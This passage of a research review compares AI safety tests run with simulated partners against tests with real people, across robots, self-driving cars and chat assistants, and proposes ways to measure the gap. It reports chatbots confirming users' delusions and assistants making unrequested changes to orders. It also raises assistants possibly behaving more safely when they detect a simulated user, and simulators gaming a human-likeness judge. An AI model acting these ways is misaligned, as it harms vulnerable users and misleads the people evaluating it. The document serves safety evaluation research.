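The loop addresses one weakness of a fixed clone by updating the model as people change how they play. The simulated person still doesn't react to the robot, because each simulated ball is drawn independently of what the robot just did. The study also measures rally length, not safety. The practice rounds are safe enough for a player at the far end of a table, but they would be riskier for patients a robot was learning to lift. Developers could limit the robot's speed and force in the early rounds, but people might then get used to a slower robot than the final one.

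### Ranking robots without measuring their danger

Simulation can poorly predict how often a robot acts unsafely, even when the task involves no human partner. In *ManiGuard*, Peng, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested robots on household jobs such as taking a dish from a crowded table. The robots run on models that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. Each job has separate rules for success and safety, so a robot that fetches the dish but knocks over a glass is counted as successful but unsafe.

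The researchers tested three of these models on matched simulated and physical tasks. They ran each of 12 combinations of model, task and conditions 30 times in simulation and 30 times on a real robot. They then calculated the correlation between the simulated and real rates, which is close to 0 when the two rates are unrelated.

| Measure | Correlation between simulated and real rates |
| --- | --- |
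| Completed the task | 0.91 |
| Completed it safely | 0.88 |
| Broke a safety rule | 0.09 |

Peng and colleagues conclude that simulation predicts which policy is safer, but not how unsafe it is. Simulation did rank the models correctly on completing tasks safely, but that measure depends heavily on whether a model can complete the tasks at all. The ranking for breaking safety rules held up in only two of six cases, so a developer would have learned very little from the simulation about which robot will knock over fewer glasses.

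Noise may explain part of the low correlation. With 30 runs, a measured violation rate of 20% has a standard error of about 7 percentage points, so rates that are close together will often come out in the wrong order. The scoring also differed, since software checked the simulated runs and a person scored the physical ones. Still, the same kinds of accident appeared in both. For example, the robot knocked over an object before opening a drawer both in simulation and in reality. Simulation was therefore useful for discovering what could go wrong, though it couldn't reliably estimate how often.

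The study also shows that a robot can look safe by doing nothing. Before extra training, the models broke safety rules in only 17% to 22% of simulated runs, but they rarely completed a task and often touched nothing. One of them, π₀.₅, broke a rule in 54% of the runs in which it touched an object. After training, it touched objects twice as often but broke a rule in only 21% of the runs in which it touched one. Adding a person to these tasks would introduce another source of error, since the simulation would have to reproduce the person's behavior accurately as well as the physics.

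### Simulated road users

Driving conventions are often safety rules. Drivers rely on others to keep to one side, give way at junctions and stop at red lights, and a car that follows a different convention can kill someone. Designers can give a simulated car a map showing which way each lane runs and penalize it for driving the wrong way, so a self-driving car is unlikely to pick the wrong side of the road by chance the way the drivers in the simulated traffic game did. Much of right of way is harder to write down, such as when a merging driver can expect the next car to make room.

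The simplest simulated road users replay recorded traffic, so they don't react to the tested car. If a recorded driver slowed down to let another car merge, the replayed driver slows down at the same moment even if the tested car cuts in much more aggressively, so the test makes aggressive merging look safe. Careful braking can look dangerous, because if the tested car brakes earlier than the recorded one did, the replayed car behind may drive into it.

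Clones of human drivers can react, but they tend to crash into each other, and pure self-play may settle on conventions that people don't use. Cornelisse and Vinitsky (2024), in *Human-Compatible Driving Partners through Data-Regularized Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, combine the two. All the cars train together by self-play, with a small penalty for driving differently from a clone of human drivers. In simplified form, the objective is

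max over π of J(π, π) − λ D(π, π_BC),

where π_BC is the clone and D is the difference between the two policies. This is the same idea that Dizdarević and colleagues used to repair their Hanabi clones.

A small penalty can determine which of several equally good conventions a policy learns. Suppose keeping left and keeping right both earn 100 points, and the recorded drivers keep right. If D is 2 for a policy that keeps right and 40 for one that keeps left, then subtracting λD with λ = 0.1 leaves totals of 99.8 and 96, so training favors keeping right. Lerer and Peysakhovich had already found in their traffic game that a small sample of a group's driving made self-play much more likely to reach that group's convention.

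The penalty can also preserve bad habits. Suppose the recorded drivers often roll through stop signs. If stopping fully would add 0.1 points to the return by preventing crashes but increase D by 2, the penalty would rise by 0.2, so the cars would learn to keep rolling. The penalty also pulls the cars toward the clone in situations missing from the recordings. Cornelisse and Vinitsky used only 30 minutes of human driving, which is unlikely to include many road closures.

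Their simulated cars reached their goals 93% of the time, left the road 3.5% of the time and collided 3% of the time. They also drove more like the recorded people. These are good results for simulated road users, but a 3% collision rate in scenes that last only seconds is far higher than the rate for people. A developer couldn't estimate a car's real crash rate by counting its crashes with partners like these.

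Another approach relies on scale. In *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, Cusumano-Towner and colleagues (2025) trained simulated cars on 1.6 billion kilometers of driving without any human data. The resulting policy beat earlier ones on three driving benchmarks, including tests based on recorded human traffic. In simulation, it averaged 17.5 years of continuous driving between incidents, but that figure isn't an estimate of how it would do among people on real roads.

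Researchers at Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, set up a public competition to build better simulated road users. In *The Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge*, Montali and colleagues (2023) call simulating realistic, interactive agents a key task in developing self-driving software, and say they want simulators that can both train and evaluate driving models. Entrants simulate the next eight seconds of a traffic scene 32 times and are scored on how closely the simulations match what the recorded road users did, including their speeds, the distances between them and any collisions. As in the doorway example, a model of people can match most of what they do and still be wrong about how often they yield.

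In *Imitation Is Not Enough*, Lu, Fu and colleagues (2022), another team that included Waymo researchers, trained a driving policy on more than 100,000 miles of human driving. Adding reinforcement learning in simulation, with simple rewards for avoiding collisions and staying on the road, cut failures in the most difficult scenarios by over 38% compared with imitation alone. They also measured these failures in simulation.

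### Waymo's record on real roads

Waymo analyzed more than 270 million miles that its driverless cars drove among ordinary road users through June 2026. It found that they were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers (*Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*, *Fortune*, November 2026). The analysis is Waymo's own, and the result depends on which human drivers count as comparable. Even so, this is by far the largest body of evidence in this field on physical harm to people who never agreed to take part in an experiment. This evidence makes it hard to argue that a system developed partly in simulation must be dangerous around real people.

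The same article describes failures that an injury rate doesn't capture. In 2026, several Waymo cars drove into a freeway construction closure, and one tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. On November 11, California barred the company's driverless cars from freeways. Waymo said no collisions or injuries had resulted, and paused driverless freeway rides nationwide for the second time that year. A week later, its cars were still giving more than half a million rides a week on city streets.

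Entering a closure is a safety event even if nobody is hurt, because road workers rely on traffic staying out. Both incidents also involved conventions that temporarily replace the usual ones. When patrol cars slow down across every lane, drivers are supposed to stay behind them, although they could normally overtake a slow car. A simulator built from ordinary traffic might contain few examples of this, which could explain the incidents. But the cars might also have failed to recognize the patrol cars or the closure, or had an outdated map, and simulated partners would not have caused any of those problems.

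The causes of the low injury rate are just as hard to identify. Waymo's cars have sensors that face in every direction, are never impaired by alcohol or fatigue, and learn from real driving as well as simulated driving. The company also chooses where they operate. Other drivers may have learned to expect a cautious car and adjusted their driving. Isolating the effect of simulated road users would require comparing cars on the same roads that differ only in the partners they trained with, and the fleet's record contains no such comparison.

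The transfer gap can't be calculated from the record either. Suppose comparable human drivers have one injury crash per million miles. Waymo's cars, with 82% fewer, would have 0.18. If the company's simulator had predicted 0.05 for the same software and roads, the transfer gap would be +0.13 crashes per million miles, and the cars would be more dangerous with real people than in simulation. If it had predicted 0.30, the gap would be −0.12. The 82% reduction would be the same in both cases.

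## Language assistants tested with simulated users and with people

Researchers can compare simulated and real partners much more easily for a chat assistant than for a car, because they can give both partners the same written task and the same assistant. In the larger experiments of this kind, assistants usually did worse with people than with simulated users. But these experiments mostly measured task success, and the main tests of harmful behavior used only simulated users.

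### How a user simulator works

A user simulator is a language model that plays the human user. Its instructions usually describe who the person is, what they want and what they know. For example, it might play a customer who wants to exchange a luggage set but doesn't have the order number. The simulator writes a message, the assistant replies, and they continue until the simulator ends the conversation or they reach a limit. Naous, Boutilier and colleagues (2026), in *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback*, write the probability of a whole conversation as

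P = Π P_U(uₜ₊₁ | cₜ) · P_A(aₜ₊₁ | cₜ, uₜ₊₁),

where cₜ is the conversation so far, u is the user's next message, a is the assistant's reply, P_U is the simulator and P_A is the assistant. Replacing the simulator with a person changes only P_U. But each message becomes part of the conversation that follows, so a vague opening message can affect everything after it.

Unlike cloned game partners, many user simulators are general-purpose models guided only by a written prompt. These models normally serve as helpful assistants.

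Developers use simulators to test assistants and to train them. Qian, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *UserRL*, built eight environments for both purposes, including travel booking, customer service and guessing games. During training, the assistant attempts each task eight times with a simulated user. The training method, a form of reinforcement learning, then makes the assistant's choices in the better conversations more likely. In the standard version, each conversation gets the weight

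A = (R − μ) / σ,

where R is its score, and μ and σ are the average and standard deviation of the eight scores. If the average is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.2, a conversation that scores 0.9 gets a weight of +2 and one that scores 0.3 gets −1. A single training run takes up to about four million simulated replies (2,000 tasks, 15 passes through them, 8 conversations and 16 turns), far more than any team could collect from people.

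### The Oxford medical study

The largest of these comparisons concerns medical advice. For *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) recruited 1,298 adults in the UK and asked them to imagine being the patient in one or two of ten scenarios. In one, a 20-year-old student suddenly gets a very severe headache at the cinema. Participants listed the conditions they thought were relevant and chose one of five courses of action, from looking after themselves at home to calling an ambulance. Three doctors had written the scenarios and agreed on the best course of action for each, and four other doctors had listed the relevant conditions.

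The researchers randomly assigned participants to use GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to a control group that used whatever they normally would at home, mostly internet search or their own knowledge. Each group gave 600 answers. The researchers also gave the scenarios directly to the three models, and had a language model play the patient in 300 more conversations with these models.

| Who answered | Named a relevant condition | Chose the best course of action |
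| --- | --- | --- |
| Models alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| Simulated patients using the models | 60.7% | 57.3% |
| People using the models | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |

The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the people who used a model. The groups did about equally well at choosing what to do. So people got no measurable benefit from using the models, even though the models could nearly always identify a relevant condition.

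Results with simulated patients predicted part of this failure. The simulated patients named a relevant condition 34 percentage points less often than the models alone, while people did so at least 60 points less often. But the simulated patients chose the best course of action about as often as the models alone, and at least 13 points more often than people. This second mismatch between simulated patients and people matters more for safety, because someone who chooses the wrong course of action may stay at home when they need an ambulance. The score also counts overcautious choices as wrong, but participants in all four groups tended to underestimate how urgent the situation was.

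The simulated patients also poorly predicted which scenarios people would find hard. When simulated patients did 10 points better on one scenario than on another, people did only 2 to 3 points better at choosing an action, and no better at naming conditions. The simulated patients were far too uniform. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, either all ten chose the best action or none did. Medical exam questions also poorly predicted how people would do. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on questions about a scenario's conditions, while people using that model scored below 20% on the scenario.

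Bean and colleagues examined the conversations to find where the errors arose. On average, the models mentioned a relevant condition in about 69% of conversations with people, 26 percentage points less often than when they had the full scenario. People then left many of these correct suggestions out of their answers, which lowered the score by at least another 34 points. People had little to help them choose among the suggestions. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and only 34% of these were relevant. People's final lists were only slightly more accurate, at 39%.

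The researchers also read 30 of the conversations. In 16, the person's first message left out important information, and the person mentioned more symptoms later in only 7 of those. Some people asked narrow questions, such as whether stress could be the cause. One seemed to withhold information to see whether the model would still get the answer right. The models also made mistakes. Two people sent very similar descriptions of bleeding around the brain. One got advice to lie down in a dark room, and the other got the correct advice to seek emergency care.

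Bean and colleagues collected this data between August and October 2024. The models are now more than two years old, so the scores are not good estimates of how people would do with current assistants, which may ask better questions. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to do better on medical benchmarks but say it is unclear whether people using them would benefit. The models' age doesn't explain the difference between simulated patients and people, though, because both used the same three models. The participants weren't ill, and real patients might describe their symptoms more carefully or, if they were frightened, less clearly.

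### Customer service with 451 people

Newer simulators might imitate people better. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, tested 31 of them on τ-bench, a widely used benchmark where an assistant handles requests from customers of an airline or an online shop. The assistant can look up and change records, and a program checks whether the final records are correct. The researchers recruited 451 people in the United States to play the customers, and three people did each of the 165 tasks. The simulators did the same tasks, all with GPT-5.2 as the assistant.

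The researchers summarized how closely each simulator resembled people in a User-Sim Index from 0 to 100:

USI = [D1 + D2 + D3 + D4 + 100 × (1 − ECE) + Eval] / 6.

The first four terms compare how users write (D1), how much information they give at once (D2), how they ask questions and express doubt (D3), and how they react to problems (D4). Each is an average over several measures, and each measure gets the score

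100 × 2 min(M, H) / (M + H),

where M is the simulator's value and H is the value for people. For example, GPT-4o was polite in 49.0% of its messages and people were in 15.3%, which gives a score of 48. ECE is the difference between the assistant's success rates with the simulator and with people, averaged over five groups of tasks sorted by difficulty. Eval measures how closely the simulator's ratings of the assistant match people's.

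The best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0. Different groups of people, compared with each other in the same way, scored 92.7. Outside OpenAI's GPT series, more capable models were not reliably better simulators. The four models that other teams trained to act like users or people scored between 46.9 and 67.2.

The general-purpose simulators were too cooperative. People wrote messages of three words or fewer 29% of the time, compared with 1% for GPT-4o. In one task, a customer wanted to return an air purifier. The person typed just a name and postcode, had trouble identifying the order, and took eight turns. GPT-4o explained everything in polite, complete sentences and finished in three. When the assistant made a mistake, simulators tended to suggest something else, while people were more likely to complain. The assistant completed 63.6% of tasks with people. Most of the general-purpose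 simulators overstated this rate. The highest was 77.8%, a return gap of about −14 points.

These success rates come from the program that checks the records, and people often disagreed with it. They considered the task successful in 71% of the conversations that the program marked as failures, and unsuccessful or only partly successful in a third of those that the program marked as successes.

The index could also mislead a developer who used it to choose a simulator for a safety test. GPT-4o had one of the worst scores for writing style (31.5) but the lowest ECE (0.096) of the 16 simulators in the study's main table. The ECE between groups of people was 0.081, and DeepSeek-V3.1's was 0.119. These differences are small enough to be noise, but they suggest that a simulator doesn't have to sound like a person to predict how often the assistant will succeed. A safety test needs a simulator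 that leads the assistant into the same dangerous mistakes as people do, and the index doesn't measure this.

Telling a simulator to be more difficult didn't solve the problem. Zhou and colleagues instructed GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, express uncertainty and push back. On 50 tasks, it became less polite, which brought it closer to people. But it expressed uncertainty in 13% of messages, compared with 6% for people. Its index fell from 70.9 to 64.6, and its ECE rose from 0.18 to 0.29. *RealUserSim*, which builds simulated users from profiles of real conversations, describes a similar problem in which models exaggerate handwritten instructions about how to behave.

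The gap may be larger than these results suggest. Zhou and colleagues kept only the conversations that GPT-5 judged to be responsible role-play. In a check of 51 conversations, GPT-5 rejected 15, including 6 that one of the researchers had accepted. Some of the rejected participants may have been careless or confused, as some real customers are.

### Different groups of people

Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, also used τ-bench, but recruited people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. The assistant was GPT-4o. Before involving people, they tested it with four simulators on the benchmark's 115 shopping tasks. Its success rate ranged from 67.0% to 75.9% when only the simulator changed.

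The tests with people used 18 tasks at six levels of difficulty, ranging from tasks the assistant had failed in all five attempts with a simulated user to tasks it had completed in all five. The average success rate with simulated users was therefore 50% by design. The average with Americans was 45.2%, but the two averages were close because large errors in opposite directions partly canceled out. At the hardest level, where the assistant had never succeeded with simulated users, it succeeded 30.8% of the time with people. On tasks where it had succeeded 60% of the time with simulated users, it succeeded only 39.0% of the time with people. The average error across the levels was 15.1 percentage points.

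Even a perfect simulator would have produced some of this error. An assistant with a true success rate of 20% on a task has a 33% chance (0.8⁵) of failing five times in a row, which would put the task at the hardest level. After those failures, it would probably do better in any new set of attempts, with people or with simulated users.

That doesn't explain why the error differed between groups, because the researchers compared each group with the same simulated results. The average error was 11.7 points for white speakers of Standard American English and 20.3 for Black speakers of African American Vernacular English (AAVE). The assistant also succeeded less often with the AAVE speakers, in 39.4% of tasks compared with 50.6%. This difference was largest among people aged 55 and over (33.4% compared with 52.1%), although only 22 AAVE speakers were that old. A developer who tested only with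 simulated users would not have found this disparity. The differences between countries were not statistically significant.

One of the study's measures comes close to a safety event. The assistant sometimes took an action that the task didn't call for, such as changing an order that should have stayed the same. This happened in 5.6% of conversations with simulated users and in 7.6% to 13.3% of those with people, depending on the group. If each of these conversations counts as one safety event, the transfer gap is between +2.0 and +7.7 percentage points. This estimate is rough because some of the extra actions may have been harmless, and because the simulated rate probably comes from 90 conversations, only five of which would have included an extra action.

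The causes of failure also differed. Seshadri and colleagues examined 45 failed conversations with simulated users and 45 with people. The assistant was at fault in 49% of the failures with simulated users and the user in 40%. In the failures with people, the assistant was at fault in 24% and the user in 62%. People misunderstood the task or left out part of the request more often than simulated users did. A developer who fixed only the failures found in simulation would make the assistant better at carrying out clear requests, but might never teach it to check an unclear request before changing someone's order.

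### When assistants do better with people

Qian and colleagues found the opposite in a small test. They trained assistants with 4 billion and 8 billion parameters and tested both on two guessing games. In one, the assistant asks questions to work out what the user is thinking of. With GPT-4o as the user, the smaller assistant won 25 of 41 games and the larger one won 23. With real people, both won 32. In the other game, the assistant has to uncover the hidden twist in a story, and the smaller one's score rose from 0.18 with the simulated user to 0.30 with real people.

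The real people were five computer science PhD students, and they sometimes gave hints. GPT-4o usually answered "yes," "no" or "maybe," but one student volunteered that an event had happened in the past, though not very long ago. The students were told not to reveal the answer, and the researchers say that other participants might behave differently. Even so, the result shows that people can be more helpful than a simulator, as they may have been in the robot handovers.

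The students could give useful hints because they knew the answer, but a patient who doesn't know which symptoms matter can't give a medical assistant that kind of help. Some people in Bean and colleagues' study noticed a model's mistakes and steered the conversation away from them, so people can also sometimes make an assistant safer.

### Simulated people in distress

Researchers can't ethically expose suicidal people to an untested chatbot to see whether it makes them worse, so several teams have built safety tests with simulated people in distress. These tests measure potentially harmful behavior directly, unlike most of the studies above, but they don't include real users for comparison.

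*VERA-MH* (Belli, Bentley and colleagues, 2026) tests how chatbots respond to users who may be suicidal. Clinicians helped design 100 personas, of which 30 have a high risk of suicide, 30 a medium risk, 30 a low risk and 10 no risk. A language model plays each persona in two conversations of up to 30 turns. A second model then answers up to 35 questions about each conversation, such as whether the chatbot failed to do something important. The answers produce ratings in five areas, including whether the chatbot noticed the risk, asked about it and guided the person to human help. When clinicians used the same questions, they agreed with each other well (0.77 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance), and the judging models agreed with them about as well.

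The simulated users needed a lot of correction. Early versions wrote several grammatically perfect paragraphs at a time and thanked the chatbot profusely. The researchers changed the instructions, and many simulated users now leave in apparent frustration. Belli and colleagues are cautious about whether this makes them realistic. Clinicians rated the conversations for realism, but it is unclear what the right comparison was. The clinicians may know talk therapy transcripts best, and people are usually more direct with a chatbot than with a therapist. The researchers also worry that a model will play a stereotype of a group instead of a person, so they left race out of the personas and don't tell the simulator the persona's name.

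*A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health* (Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues, 2026) covers a wider range of conditions with a test called SIM-VAIL. The test combines five vulnerabilities, such as depression and psychosis, with six things a user might want, such as approval for a risky plan. The researchers ran each of the 30 combinations three times with each of nine chatbots, producing 810 conversations. Claude Sonnet 4.5 played the users, and judging models rated the chatbots' behavior from 1 (not concerning) to 10 (clearly harmful).

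Concerning behavior was widespread and tended to increase as conversations went on. It was most severe with simulated users who had psychosis or mania. Newer chatbots generally did better than older ones from the same company, except for xAI's Grok. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the best average, 1.02, followed by GPT-5 at 3.02. When the researchers had GPT-5 play the users and judge the replies, Claude Sonnet 4.5's average rose to 1.9. They retested only that chatbot, so it is hard to say how much the choice of simulator affected the ranking.

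They also rewrote a chatbot's first seriously concerning reply to make it safer, then let the conversation continue. The chatbot's replies stayed less concerning for at least the next five turns. This could help developers decide when to intervene, though a real person in a manic episode might keep pressing the chatbot in ways the simulated one didn't.

The simulated conversations seemed realistic to the 27 clinicians who rated 488 exchanges from them. They judged that 44% read as genuine and only 1% were clearly artificial. Belli and colleagues' question about what to compare such conversations with applies to these ratings too, because a set of believable exchanges may still not be representative of real conversations. Weilnhammer and colleagues describe their simulated users as approximations that were not calibrated against real patients.

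Simulation may be more reliable for comparing two conditions than for estimating a rate, because an error that affects both conditions, such as simulated users being too articulate, might largely cancel out. In *Lost in Delusion*, Aquilina, Nihalani and colleagues (2026) gave 30 personas the same growing distress in two versions, one with a delusion and one without. In the version with a delusion, fewer than 5% of replies from Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.5 confirmed it to any degree, compared with 41% for Llama 3.3 70B and 53% to 61% for three smaller models. The chatbots detected distress about equally often in both versions, but some were up to 4.5 times less likely to direct the user to help when there was a delusion.

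It cancels out only if the two versions are otherwise identical. *The Illusion of Intervention* warns that changing one thing in a simulated experiment can also change the simulated people. For example, giving a character a delusion might lead the model to make the character younger or more isolated too, because those traits go together in its training data. Aquilina and colleagues checked for differences in wording between the two versions, and their main conclusions held after they adjusted for them. This makes the comparison more convincing, but a change in personality might not show up in word counts.

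### From test results to rates in real use

These tests can't directly predict how often a chatbot will harm real users. If pₖ is the share of conversations with users of type k, and fₖ is the chatbot's failure rate with that type, the overall failure rate is

F = Σ pₖ fₖ.

In VERA-MH, 90% of the personas have some risk of suicide, so a test's average failure rate would not apply to ordinary use, where most conversations are about something else. A developer could correct for this by using the real values of pₖ, but the values of fₖ would still come from simulated users and could be too high or too low. SIM-VAIL's simulated users tried to provoke failures, and a conversation ended once one occurred. That probably exaggerates how often chatbots fail with similar people who aren't trying to provoke them. But its 30 profiles also leave out many real problems. The results are better understood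 as a list of failures that can happen than as a lower bound on the risk, which is how Weilnhammer and colleagues describe them.

A small error in fₖ can affect many people. Belli and colleagues cite an OpenAI report that 1.2 million people a week express suicidal intent or plans to ChatGPT. If each person had one such conversation a week, and a chatbot handled 1% of them dangerously in simulation but 3% with real people, the simulation would predict 12,000 dangerous conversations a week when there were 36,000.

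An assistant might also behave more safely when it recognizes that a user is simulated, which would make the test results too reassuring. Weilnhammer and colleagues found no conversation in which a chatbot recognized that it was part of an automated test. This is some evidence against the problem, but a chatbot could respond to signs of a simulated user without mentioning them. There are many such signs. For example, in Zhou and colleagues' 50-task comparison, GPT-5-mini used a dash in 59% of its messages when playing a customer, while people did so in 1.7% of theirs. Researchers could test for this by rewriting real users' messages in a simulator's style, keeping the content the same, and seeing whether the assistant's replies became safer.

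### Training more realistic simulators

Some researchers now train simulators on real conversations instead of relying on a prompt. Naous and colleagues used about 130,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection of people's chats with ChatGPT. Their simulators learned through behavior cloning to predict the user's next message. Before each message, the simulators also learned to write a private evaluation of the assistant's last reply, with a rating from 1 to 5. People don't usually write down such evaluations, so the researchers had Gemini 3.1 Pro infer them from the conversations.

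The training made the simulators write much more like people. On a style measure where 1 is a perfect match, the largest simulator scored 0.85, while a model of the same size that was only prompted scored 0.51. But the trained simulator was slightly worse at criticizing the assistant at the same points as real users did (69.9 compared with 72.4 out of 100). A simulator that writes more like a person evidently doesn't always react more like one, and its reactions matter more in a safety test.

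Naous and colleagues also left out conversations that OpenAI's moderation tool had flagged as toxic. This precaution is reasonable, but it may have removed many of the angry or disturbed users a safety test would need.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards*, trained simulators to write messages that a judge couldn't tell apart from the real user's. The judge, another language model, sees both messages and gives a score s from 1, if the real one seems more likely to be human, to 7, if the simulator's does. The reward is

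r = [min(s, 5) − 1] / 6.

In early experiments, simulators learned to seem much more human than the real person. Capping s at 5 removes any benefit from doing so.

The researchers then asked 360 people to pick the real user's message from each pair. In chats with an assistant, they picked the simulator's message 57% of the time. They picked messages from a simulator trained only to imitate users 49% of the time, so imitation alone was already hard to detect. But people judged only one message at a time. A simulated patient could pass this test with every message and still be much better than a real patient at choosing among the assistant's suggestions, which was the larger problem in the Oxford study.

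It is less clear whether assistants trained with better simulators do better with people. Naous and colleagues report that their simulators produced better assistants than prompted simulators did. Using the simulator's own ratings as the reward worked about as well as using a separate judge and cut computation by more than half. But relying on these ratings could be risky for users with a delusion, because a simulated user might give a high rating to a reply that confirms the delusion, and the assistant would then learn to give more replies like it.

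In Qian and colleagues' experiments, assistants generally scored higher if they had trained with GPT-4o as the user instead of a cheaper model. But GPT-4o also played the user in the test, and the researchers think this match probably explains the improvement. Their five students played only with assistants that had already been trained, so those games can't show whether the training helped. To find out, researchers would need people to use two assistants that differed only in their training simulator.

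## How to measure the gap

To measure an agent's transfer gap, a developer has to count the same safety event for that agent with both people and a proxy. Almost none of the studies so far did this. The arithmetic is simple, but accidents are rare and people differ, so most of the work is choosing what to count, whom to test and how many encounters to run.

### What to estimate

For an agent with policy π, the transfer gap is

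G(π) = C(π, H) − C(π, P),

where C is the average number of safety events per encounter, H is a person drawn at random from those who will meet the agent, and P is the proxy. Both terms need the same frozen agent, the same mix of starting situations and the same rule for counting events. If a robot collides with people in 5% of encounters and with the proxy in 2%, the gap is +3 percentage points.

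A report of the gap should include the collision rates with both simulated partners and people. A three-point rise from 2% to 5% means the robot hits people two and a half times as often as its developers expected, while a rise from 30% to 33% is a small relative increase. A gap of zero doesn't prove that a robot is safe, since it could hit both simulated partners and people in 30% of encounters.

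Developers also use proxies to choose between agents, which only requires the proxy to rank them correctly. Suppose three agents collide with people in 2%, 4% and 8% of encounters, and with the proxy in 0.2%, 0.4% and 0.8%. The ranking is correct and the two sets of rates correlate perfectly, but every agent collides with people ten times as often as with the proxy. Li, Hsu and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation*, explicitly aimed to rank policies correctly rather than reproduce real results exactly. That is sensible when deciding which design to develop further, but a decision to release an agent depends on its actual collision rate with people.

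Rank correlation also treats small and large mistakes alike. Li and colleagues propose a measure called the mean maximum rank violation:

MMRV = (1/N) Σᵢ maxⱼ |Rᵢ − Rⱼ| · 1[simulation misorders i and j],

where Rᵢ is the real result of agent i, N is the number of agents, and the bracket equals 1 when the simulation puts two agents in the wrong order. Suppose three agents collide with people in 1%, 2% and 10% of encounters. A proxy that swaps the 1% and 2% agents has a rank correlation of 0.5, and so does a proxy that swaps the 2% and 10% agents. Their MMRVs are 0.67 and 5.3 points. However, a developer who only wanted the safest agent would do better with the proxy that has the higher MMRV, because it still puts the 1% agent on top.

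How closely a proxy resembles people is a separate matter again. Simmons and colleagues compared their handicapped partners with people using the energy distance,

E(X, Y) = 2E|X − Y| − E|X − X′| − E|Y − Y′|,

where X and X′ are two randomly chosen people, Y and Y′ are two randomly chosen proxies, and each vertical-bar term is the difference in behavior between two players. The distance is zero only if the two groups behave identically. Suppose half of all people take 0.5 seconds to step aside and half take 1.5, while every proxy takes 1.0. The averages match, but the energy distance is 1.0 − 0.5 − 0 = 0.5, so the measure picks up the missing slow people.

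A measure of how closely simulated partners resemble real people doesn't show a developer whether slow people get hit. Simmons and colleagues put 22 features of play on a common scale, so a difference in how long someone presses a key counts as much as a difference in how quickly they correct a dangerous tilt. The User-Sim Index for chat assistants has a similar weakness, since one of the least human-sounding simulators predicted success rates best.

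### Deciding what to count

Researchers should name the safety events before anyone meets the agent, or they may be tempted to decide afterward that a particular bump didn't count. In their tests of household robots, Peng and colleagues wrote each safety rule as a logical formula and turned it into a small program that checked every step. The program never intervened, and the robot carried on after breaking a rule. Rules already broken before the robot touched anything didn't count. The robot broke a rule in 6% to 21% of successful runs, depending on its model.

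For a robot that shares a corridor with people, the list might include any contact, any time the moving robot comes within 30 cm of a person, and any press of the emergency stop. Recording who moved into whom would distinguish a robot that hits people from one that people walk into. The same rules have to apply in simulation. They didn't in the bathing and scratching trials.

The rate also needs a denominator that an agent can't increase by working faster. The number of encounters would work, counting one each time the robot and a person come within two meters of each other. Encounters where the robot stood still should be listed separately, because a robot that does nothing will usually look safe.

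A finding of no harm is more reliable when researchers have looked thoroughly for harm. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical reviewers, recommends asking how thorough the detection methods were, how many patients took part and for how long. Most of the Overcooked studies would fail on detection because they recorded deliveries but not collisions.

### Choosing situations and people

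Each encounter with a person should have a simulated twin that starts from the same situation. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025) did this in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, using a robot arm that picked up toy kitchen items. They found that pairing one real trial with one simulated trial is often uninformative, because a tiny change in position can alter the result. So they used the same random seed for the robot's policy in both trials and averaged 20 simulated runs from slightly different positions within a 2 cm square. A developer could do the same with a proxy. If the robot and the proxy collide in 3 of 20 runs from one doorway, the predicted collision rate for that doorway is 15%, which is more useful than a single yes or no.

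The participants need to resemble the people who will meet the agent, including people who have never seen one. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (Song, Kluger and colleagues, 2026) shows that when the outcomes researchers observe differ systematically from those they miss, the estimate is biased whether or not they use a model's predictions. Confident volunteers may get out of a robot's way faster than the average pedestrian, and more simulation would not reveal this difference. For the same reason, researchers should keep the data from participants who get bored, stop moving or test the robot's limits.

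If each person meets several agents, researchers should randomize the order. They should also report the gap by encounter number. Suppose a robot collides with people in 8% of first encounters and 2% of tenth encounters, but with the proxy, which never learns, in 4% of all encounters. The gap starts at +4 points and ends at −2. The average over ten encounters could easily be near zero, which would hide the danger to newcomers.

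If a collision could injure someone, the developer has to expose people to the robot in stages. The developer might begin with people in virtual reality, as in the RIGID study, then use a padded robot at a quarter of its normal speed with a supervisor holding the emergency stop, and raise the speed only after a set number of encounters without a safety event. An emergency stop should count as a safety event. Otherwise, an alert supervisor would make an unsafe robot look safe. The developer needs to measure safety separately at each stage, because people may behave differently around a slow robot than around a fast one.

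### A planned test of cross-play

Simmons and colleagues have designed a study that uses their spacecraft-landing game to test whether cross-play ranks training methods in the same order as people do. As of October 2026, the study had ethical approval but had not yet taken place.

One hundred participants will each play 20 episodes alone, 20 with each of four types of agent in random order, and 20 more alone. Each episode lasts about ten seconds, so a session takes roughly 20 minutes. One type of agent trains with the handicapped partners, one by fictitious co-play, one with a population of ordinary agents, and one jointly with a single partner. The researchers will train ten agents of each type, and ten people will play with each agent, so a single unusual training run can't determine the result.

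They plan to analyze the scores with a mixed-effects model:

yᵢⱼ = β₀ + βⱼ + uᵢ + vⱼₖ + εᵢⱼ.

yᵢⱼ is person i's average score with agent type j. β₀ is the typical score with the agents trained on handicapped partners, and βⱼ is how much that changes with type j. uᵢ is how much better or worse this person plays than others, vⱼₖ is how much better or worse this particular agent is than others of its type, and εᵢⱼ is everything else. Suppose one person scores 250 and 230 with two types of agent, and another scores 50 and 30. The two people differ by 200 points, but both score 20 points higher with the first type. Because uᵢ accounts for the 200 points, they don't obscure the 20-point difference between types.

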